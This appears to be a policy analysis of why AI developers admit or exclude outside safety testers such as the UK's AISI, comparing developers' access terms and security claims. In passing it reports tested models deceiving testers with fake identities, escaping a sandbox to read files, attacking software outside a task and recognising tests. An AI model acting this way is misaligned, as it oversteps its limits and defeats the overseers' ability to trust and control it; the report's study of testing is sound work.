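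A tester's government may also have earned trust in other areas. Britain and America have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. If America trusts Britain with such material, it needs a special reason to deny AISI a few weeks of remote access to a commercial model. The EU as a body has no such history with American intelligence, so this argument is much weaker for ENISA.

Nationality is a poor criterion when a developer uses it as a proxy for a risk it could check directly. If the developer worries that a tester's computers are insecure, it can inspect them or keep the model on its own servers. A private American company with careless staff may well be a greater risk than the British government's AISI, but only the company would pass a nationality test.

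A tester's record with comparable models is the best guide to its security risk, and AISI is not known to have leaked any of Anthropic's models. To justify suddenly excluding AISI on security grounds, Anthropic would have to show that something relevant had changed between July and September. The model had barely changed, while confidence in AISI's tests had changed more. The review of the system card treats Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on Mythos 5, with no new kind of ability.

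### Why did Anthropic leave AISI out?

Fear of the British state is an unlikely explanation, because AISI was part of the British government in both July and September. Anthropic also said that it wanted to give international partners access as quickly as possible, which a company worried about foreign espionage would probably not want.

Concern about AISI's test environment fits the dates better. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the summer's accidents and had resumed them by 31 August, the day before Mythos 5.1 came out. AISI would have had to run its hacking tests mostly or entirely during that pause. AISI didn't publish its account of its security changes until 1 October, and Anthropic could reasonably have decided to wait for those changes.

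If the pause in hacking tests was the reason AISI didn't get access, it is strange that Anthropic didn't say so. The company had been open about the pause and about its own mistakes, and citing the pause would have been an easy way to answer an awkward question. The pause also wouldn't explain why AISI couldn't study the model's knowledge of biology or its honesty. Comparable American organisations got access during the same period, though the *Financial Times* report, as The Next Web relays it, doesn't establish whether they ran hacking tests.

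OpenAI's decision also counts against this explanation. AISI's August findings concerned models from both companies, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, but OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Astra to AISI about a month later. OpenAI had less cause for alarm, since Anthropic's model caused most of the trouble. But if AISI's computers had been unsafe, they would have been unsafe for Astra as well.

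The known dates don't support Butcher's claim that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, whereas the White House made its decision in late September, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A request made then could not have caused a decision Anthropic had made weeks earlier.

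An earlier instruction could have done so, though nobody has published one. The official who spoke to *Politico* described an existing policy, and the June executive order had already given the American government priority. Anthropic's announcement also supports this possibility, because it presented wider access as something to arrange with the government. Anthropic had used nearly the same words on 30 June, four days after the government approved who could have Mythos 5. However, AISI had Mythos 5 in July, during that earlier co-ordination, so co-ordination did not always exclude AISI.

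Anthropic may also have acted out of caution towards the US government, without being told to. In June the government had forced Anthropic's two best models off the market for nearly three weeks. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. It was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk, and RUSI thinks a company in that position has little power to refuse even voluntary requests. RUSI adds that being a trusted partner of the government may be commercially valuable. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and another ban would have badly hurt the sale of its shares.

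British officials apparently read the decision this way. They told the *Financial Times* that they feared American companies were turning protectionist in line with the administration. Caution would also explain why the two companies behaved differently. OpenAI had accepted a limited launch in June but had not faced a ban, so it had less reason to worry about how Washington would react if it gave the British a model.

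The last possibility is that Anthropic wanted to avoid a critical tester. AISI had published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 less than a month before Mythos 5.1 came out. If it had repeated the July test on the new model and seen similar behaviour, the story would have returned during the launch. CAISI was a safer choice. Officials had told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's latest executive order on AI into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. If that instruction was still in force in September, AISI was much more likely than CAISI to publish its findings.

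That is a motive, but no known report or official statement ties the decision to AISI's findings. Ticong comes closest, mentioning the findings alongside the exclusion without claiming that one caused the other. Anthropic also didn't act like a company trying to hide the problem. It published its own estimate that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In October it released its assessment of the July incident alongside AISI's report and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes. A week earlier it had announced employee-like access for METR, another tester that publishes unwelcome results.

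Deference to Washington is therefore the most likely explanation for the exclusion, although we can't tell from the evidence whether Anthropic was following an unpublished instruction or its own caution. The pause in hacking tests may also have contributed. Anthropic never presented the exclusion as a security measure, so it can't have used security as a pretext here, but it can fairly be criticised for leaving the public to guess the reason.

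If the US government's objection was the obstacle, Anthropic should have gone back to giving AISI early access to its new models after the government withdrew that objection in October. If Anthropic still kept AISI out, it must have had another reason that was sufficient on its own. It is unclear whether AISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 before release.

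### Is the American government's own security reason genuine?

The White House said it made its September request to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reasoning has some merit, because Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, and whoever has such a model first can fix the flaws in its own systems before anyone else knows about them.

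In June the government had also made OpenAI's domestic customers wait for GPT-5.6 Sol unless officials approved them. If it had merely disliked foreign scrutiny, it would have had no reason to inconvenience American companies. This is good evidence that officials sincerely wanted to examine new models before they spread.

It is much harder to see why AISI in particular had to wait. The senior official told *Politico* it was "Because they're American companies" and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". In these remarks, the official cited the companies' nationality and precedent, but did not describe anything that could go wrong if AISI tested a model early.

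The claim about precedent is doubtful as well. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks as the American government, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both cases could fit the policy if American officials finished first, but the public accounts don't show who did. It is also unclear why the White House needed to make a request in September if the policy already covered every new model.

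The delay would have done very little to protect America. By September, Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to private American organisations, any of which could leak it or be hacked. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had already launched when the request became public, so keeping the ordinary versions from AISI could no longer protect anybody. The request could still have reduced the risk from versions without safeguards, which customers don't get. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, theft from the developers was the more serious danger.

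Delay also harms security. Testers find weaknesses in safeguards, and if AISI finds one before a launch, criminals can't use it against American targets afterwards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he's right, the White House was withholding the model from the stronger of the two teams.

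Some of the other reasons were openly political. According to Kommersant, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of safety institutes led by Britain could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On that view, security and national advantage are the same thing, so an official could sincerely cite security while mainly protecting the advantage.

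The June order is a somewhat different case, because officials behaved as a government with a sincere fear would. They were worried about a specific way round Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

The fear may still have been exaggerated. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had "any factual basis". Anthropic was defending its product and Stamos works for an AI security company, but other people can check the claim about weaker models by running them.

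Barring foreigners was also an odd remedy, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. Officials may have chosen it because the law they had available, export control, restricts transfers to foreigners. The government also had a quarrel with Anthropic at the time. On 5 June a directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which some experts took as a response to the Pentagon dispute. The quarrel could have made officials more willing to act against Anthropic, but the restriction on OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that this was the only reason.

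Officials therefore probably had a genuine security reason in June, even if the evidence for it was weak. The September request seems to have combined a real wish to test first with a claim to control American technology. The White House dropped the request within about three weeks of the first reports. Officials may have finished their own reviews by then, or Britain may have offered assurances that neither government has published. But the only reported cause is a British minister's lobbying, which wouldn't have made American systems more secure.

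## Are developers consistent with one another and with their own conduct?

A developer's security objection to a tester looks weaker if a rival with similar secrets admits that tester, or if the developer gives other outsiders equally risky access. Both comparisons are hard to make because companies disclose only some of the terms on which they admit testers, and each discloses different ones.

Governments add to the secrecy. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether four other American companies had done the same. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. A developer's silence about AISI testing is therefore weak evidence that it denied AISI access.

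### How seven developers treat outside testers

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared outside testing at eight developers, using company documents and survey answers. The table starts from that comparison and adds newer models. Entries marked 2025 concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek's R1. A dash means the terms are not established.

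| Developer | Outside testers | Deepest access | Testing time | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular | Helpful-only version; readable chain of thought | Three days for Apollo; up to three weeks for GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI approves reports on unreleased models |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2: AISI, METR | Early versions of the model (2025) | Less than a week (2025) | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review (2025) |
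| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon: independent testers | Answers only, with filters off (2025) | Three to five weeks (2025) | Google's staff rate the results and write the reports (2025) |
| Meta | Muse Spark: Apollo | – | – | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: unnamed organisations | Helpful-only version (2025) | More than five weeks (2025) | Testers may publish after xAI's review (2025) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese government academy (2025) | Helpful-only version, no usage limits (2025) | – | Testers may publish freely after release (2025) |
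| DeepSeek | None mentioned (2025) | – | – | – |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, received a helpful-only version of the model, and that Apollo could read the model's chain of thought for only two of its three days of testing. Apollo found little misbehaviour but did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

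*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for its November models has sections on testing by METR and AISI. AISI, which had missed out on testing Mythos 5.1, evidently had access again by the launch. This fits the view that Washington's objection had been the obstacle, since the White House had reportedly dropped it a month earlier, but it fits a worry about the security of AISI's test environment equally well, since AISI had described its security improvements on 1 October. The renewed access counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to avoid a critical tester, because AISI had published more about Mythos 5's misconduct in the meantime.

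Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI gave outsiders an early version of its model to test how it refuses requests, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Meta has changed the most. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* discloses that Apollo tested Muse Spark and found that it recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen.

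In 2025 Google gave its outside testers more time than OpenAI did but shallower access. Anthropic allowed less than a week, while xAI reported more than five weeks. All four companies had valuable unreleased models to protect, so if fear of theft or distillation had determined these terms, they would probably have restricted similar things. Launch schedules, staff time and habit probably explain much of the difference.

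The most generous terms in the table are also the hardest to check. xAI and Z.ai described theirs in survey answers, and xAI named no testers who could confirm that they had five weeks. Time and depth also matter less if the tester isn't looking for the most serious dangers. Z.ai's named tester, an academy under China's industry ministry, examined what the company called "general safety issues".

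Google has been secretive about who tests its models. In April 2025 it would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the British or American government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders could not verify that Gemini 3's testers were reputable because Google's safety documents did not name them, although Google named several elsewhere. Security may be a reason for the secrecy, since a hacker who knows which small organisation has an unreleased model knows whose login details to steal. But OpenAI names its testers, who face the same risk.

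### What developers trust their testers with

The way developers handled testers' data in 2025 suggests that they did not much fear misuse by the testers they had chosen. Google, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they did not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. By not keeping logs, developers gave up a protection against criminal testers. The accidents of 2026 made developers stricter, though Anthropic, in its new conditions, asks testers to monitor their own hacking tests.

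OpenAI has also given two testers different access to the same model. In June 2026, METR (2026) received GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form, in a version without safeguards, and with the raw chain of thought. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so when it tested Astra it had to compare it with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI has a reason to limit who sees the raw chain of thought, since it is valuable to a distiller. But OpenAI had already trusted METR with Sol's, and it trusted Apollo with Astra's a few months later. No known weakness in Apollo's security explains the difference. Apollo may not have asked for access, or OpenAI may have been short of time.

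OpenAI's control of publication seems to protect its reputation as well as its secrets. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can check a report for secrets without help from a communications team, whose main job is to look after the company's reputation.

Even so, OpenAI has published embarrassing results in its own system card. AISI tested Astra on difficult hacking problems in a simulation and found that it sometimes attacked software projects outside the task. It did so in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company that used its right of approval mainly to suppress bad news would surely have left out these figures.

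### OpenAI's offer to the European Commission

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. At the time, Anthropic had not yet offered Mythos to any EU body. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that month and said the company was also contacting member states. According to IAPP, he wanted to help European institutions and utilities make sure "that they are properly defended".

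This is the clearest case of two companies treating the same institutions differently. Both had models capable of dangerous hacking and reason to fear that a careless user would let criminals gain access to them, but OpenAI apparently thought the EU's institutions were safe enough.

But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the offer. Anthropic was unpopular in Brussels, and IAPP described competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives. A company may accept a risk it would otherwise avoid if doing so can embarrass a rival, so the offer is weaker evidence about the danger than it first appears. OpenAI was also offering to help with defence, which made the Commission more like a customer than an outside tester.

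One of the two models may also have been more dangerous than the other, but Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that other models would soon become more capable too.

Anthropic made its own offer to ENISA less than three weeks after news of OpenAI's, and a cautious company could easily have needed that time. ENISA then waited until September for Anthropic's model. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by the day the Commission confirmed this access, ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also had access to Astra. OpenAI therefore showed that a developer could agree on terms with ENISA sooner. Without the terms of either agreement, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI asked for weaker safeguards or just negotiated faster.

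### Companies that host the weights

A model can run only on machines that hold its weights. Anthropic sells Claude partly through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, so it keeps the weights, its most valuable property, on other companies' computers. Google is also one of its main competitors. Contracts, encryption and limits on which employees can reach the machines protect the weights, but outsiders can't inspect most of these safeguards.

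Cloud hosting exposes a developer to a more serious risk than remote testing does. A developer that relies on a cloud company to protect its weights can't convincingly cite the risk of theft as a reason to refuse remote queries.

A developer that hosts its model with a large cloud company could still refuse to send a tester a copy without contradicting itself. Large cloud companies employ many more security specialists than a small non-profit can. A developer that doesn't own enough data centres to serve its customers also can't easily avoid outside hosting, whereas a tester can usually do its work without a copy.

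A developer that serves customers from a data centre abroad must keep the model's weights there, within reach of that country's courts and intelligence services. If it accepts this risk, it would need a special reason to deny that country's testers remote access. One such reason is fear of what the testers might learn about the model's abilities. They would see the model's answers at once, whereas a government that secretly copied encrypted weights might not be able to run them.

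Contractors pose a different risk because they may work inside a developer's systems even when nobody meant to give them access to the model. In the known case, a contractor's access helped outsiders use Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that anyone copied the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what each contractor can reach, and they can apply the same limits to testers.

### Partners with access to dangerous models

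Anthropic gives its partners remote access to models it considers too dangerous to sell to everyone. By June, about 150 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic then offered Mythos 5 to what it called "a small number of trusted partners".

The group has since become easier to join. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that, with Mythos 5.2, organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through the company's verification programmes. An experienced tester should be able to pass checks designed for companies that have never tested a frontier model.

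The other leading American developers have similar schemes. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public. Google gave the model to selected defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that they could use it without its usual guardrails.

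These restrictions are good evidence that the developers' fear of misuse is genuine. A company that keeps its best model from most of its customers loses sales, and it wouldn't need to do that just for an excuse to turn away a few testers.

The same schemes make it harder to justify excluding a particular tester because of that fear. Suppose 150 partners each have an expected number of incidents r, and the tester has an expected number q. The tester would account for a tenth of the total if q/(150r + q) = 0.1, which gives q ≈ 16.7r. Excluding the tester would therefore reduce expected misuse by a tenth only if it were about 17 times as risky as each partner. A developer might believe that about an unknown start-up, but it would be odd to believe it about an institute that had tested the developer's earlier models for years.

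Testers do use models differently from partners, however. A company in one of these programmes mostly looks for flaws in software it wants to protect, while a tester may order the model to attack as skilfully as it can, which makes accidents more likely. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

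This difference justifies stricter test conditions, but developers and testers already know how to provide them. In AISI's test of Astra, other AI models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach a real network or software project. Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills in a sandbox without public internet access. A developer worried about another accident could require such an environment instead of refusing the test. However, AISI acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it realises its surroundings are fake.

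### Tests between rivals

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results in August. Each company ran its tests on the other's models over a network, and neither handed over its weights. Both relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

A direct competitor has the strongest reason to copy a model, as well as the skill to do it. The two companies still started with each other, which shows that both considered some remote testing safe enough, even by a competitor.

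It is much weaker evidence about unreleased models, because both companies tested models that were already on sale. A rival could have bought access to those models, though not with the safeguards relaxed. The arrangement was also mutual, so a company that abused its access could expect to lose it and to have its own models abused in return. AISI and METR have no frontier models to offer in exchange, but their work depends on developers' goodwill, which gives them an even stronger reason not to abuse their access.

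### When the developer publishes its weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, DeepSeek with R1 and Z.ai with GLM-4.6. Once the weights are public, nobody needs to steal them, and a dishonest tester can do no more with the model than anyone else can. Objections to outside testing based on theft or misuse by testers therefore no longer apply to these models.

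Security objections still have some merit before a developer releases a model's weights. If a developer plans to publish its weights on 30 June and a tester leaks them on 16 June, rivals gain two weeks. If a closed model leaked, they could gain the developer's whole lead of several months. An early leak is more serious if the test might have persuaded the developer not to publish, because the developer can no longer make that choice. Giving testers remote access instead of the weights would protect against an early leak, as it does for a closed model.

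Some trade secrets still need protection after a developer publishes a model's weights. The weights reveal the model's architecture, but they don't directly reveal the training data, how the developer filtered it, or which experiments failed. A developer could reasonably keep records of these private. This trade-secret objection wouldn't apply to a tester who only wanted to use the model before its release.

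OpenAI has shared very sensitive material about a model of this kind with outside reviewers. It says that before publishing gpt-oss, it spent several weeks showing them how it had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and what the resulting versions had produced. A leak of those methods could have helped criminals do the same to the published model. OpenAI evidently believed that confidentiality agreements and a careful choice of reviewers reduced this risk enough.

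Testing before release matters especially for open-weight models, since the developer can't recall them afterwards. If fear of theft were the main obstacle to outside testing, developers that planned to give their weights away should also have been the most willing to allow it. The Future of Life Institute found nearly the opposite in 2025. It found no mention of outside tests for Llama 4 or R1, and the only tester named for GLM-4.6 was the Chinese academy. OpenAI, which kept GPT-5's weights secret, named nine outside testers.

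Three open models are a very small sample, and a developer that doesn't mention outside testing hasn't necessarily refused it. Developers that publish their weights may also assume that outsiders will test the model for free after release. But that assumption is about cost and convenience, and a developer that relies on it can't also claim that the risk of theft prevents outside testing.

### How much can developers' replies explain?

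One defense of developers' inconsistencies is that some models are more dangerous than others. This explains why Google used a small model already on sale for its trial of protected hardware, and why a company might release one model to everyone and another only to partners. It doesn't explain refusing a trusted tester remote access to a dangerous model, because the most dangerous models most need testing. OpenAI let AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular test Astra even though it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

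Companies also differ in security, which affects how much risk a tester adds. Sending a copy of the weights to a tester with ordinary defences adds more risk for a developer whose own defences are excellent. For remote access, the tester's security matters mainly because someone could steal its login, and expiring accounts limit that risk. A developer that makes this argument should be willing to state its security requirements and let testers try to meet them. Anthropic did so for hacking tests in August.

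Contracts and liability explain some of the trust that developers place in their business partners. A large cloud company that leaked a model could pay heavy damages and would lose other customers. A small non-profit couldn't pay for the loss of a frontier model, and a developer might find it hard to sue a foreign government. These differences are a good reason to treat cloud hosts differently when somebody must hold the weights. They are a less convincing reason to restrict remote testing, since there is less to lose and testers also sign confidentiality agreements. Damages also do little for the victims of a cyberattack.

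Every additional recipient adds risk, but this is equally true of the next customer, contractor or partner. A developer that keeps adding partners while turning away testers must be weighing something besides the risk. Suppose it values access for a new partner at 10 and access for a tester at 2, and puts the risk from either at 5. It will admit the partner and refuse the tester. Its fear is sincere, since it would admit both if the risk fell to 1, but the refusal also depends on how little it values being tested.

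When a company refuses a tester but accepts similar risks elsewhere, the most common explanation may be that it expects less benefit from the test. That is a mixed motive rather than a pretext. Developers will tend to undervalue testing because the public benefits from a test even when the developer doesn't. A company that says only "the risk is too high" leaves out the benefits it weighed against that risk, so outsiders can't judge whether it has the balance right.

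These replies don't explain why Apollo had three days with Astra when xAI reported giving its testers more than five weeks with Grok 4, why Google has named fewer of its testers than OpenAI, or why AISI couldn't test Mythos 5.1 for anything before release, even in a simulation. The developers haven't publicly blamed the risk of theft or espionage in any of these cases. Critics therefore have better grounds for asking these companies to explain themselves than for accusing them of lying about security.
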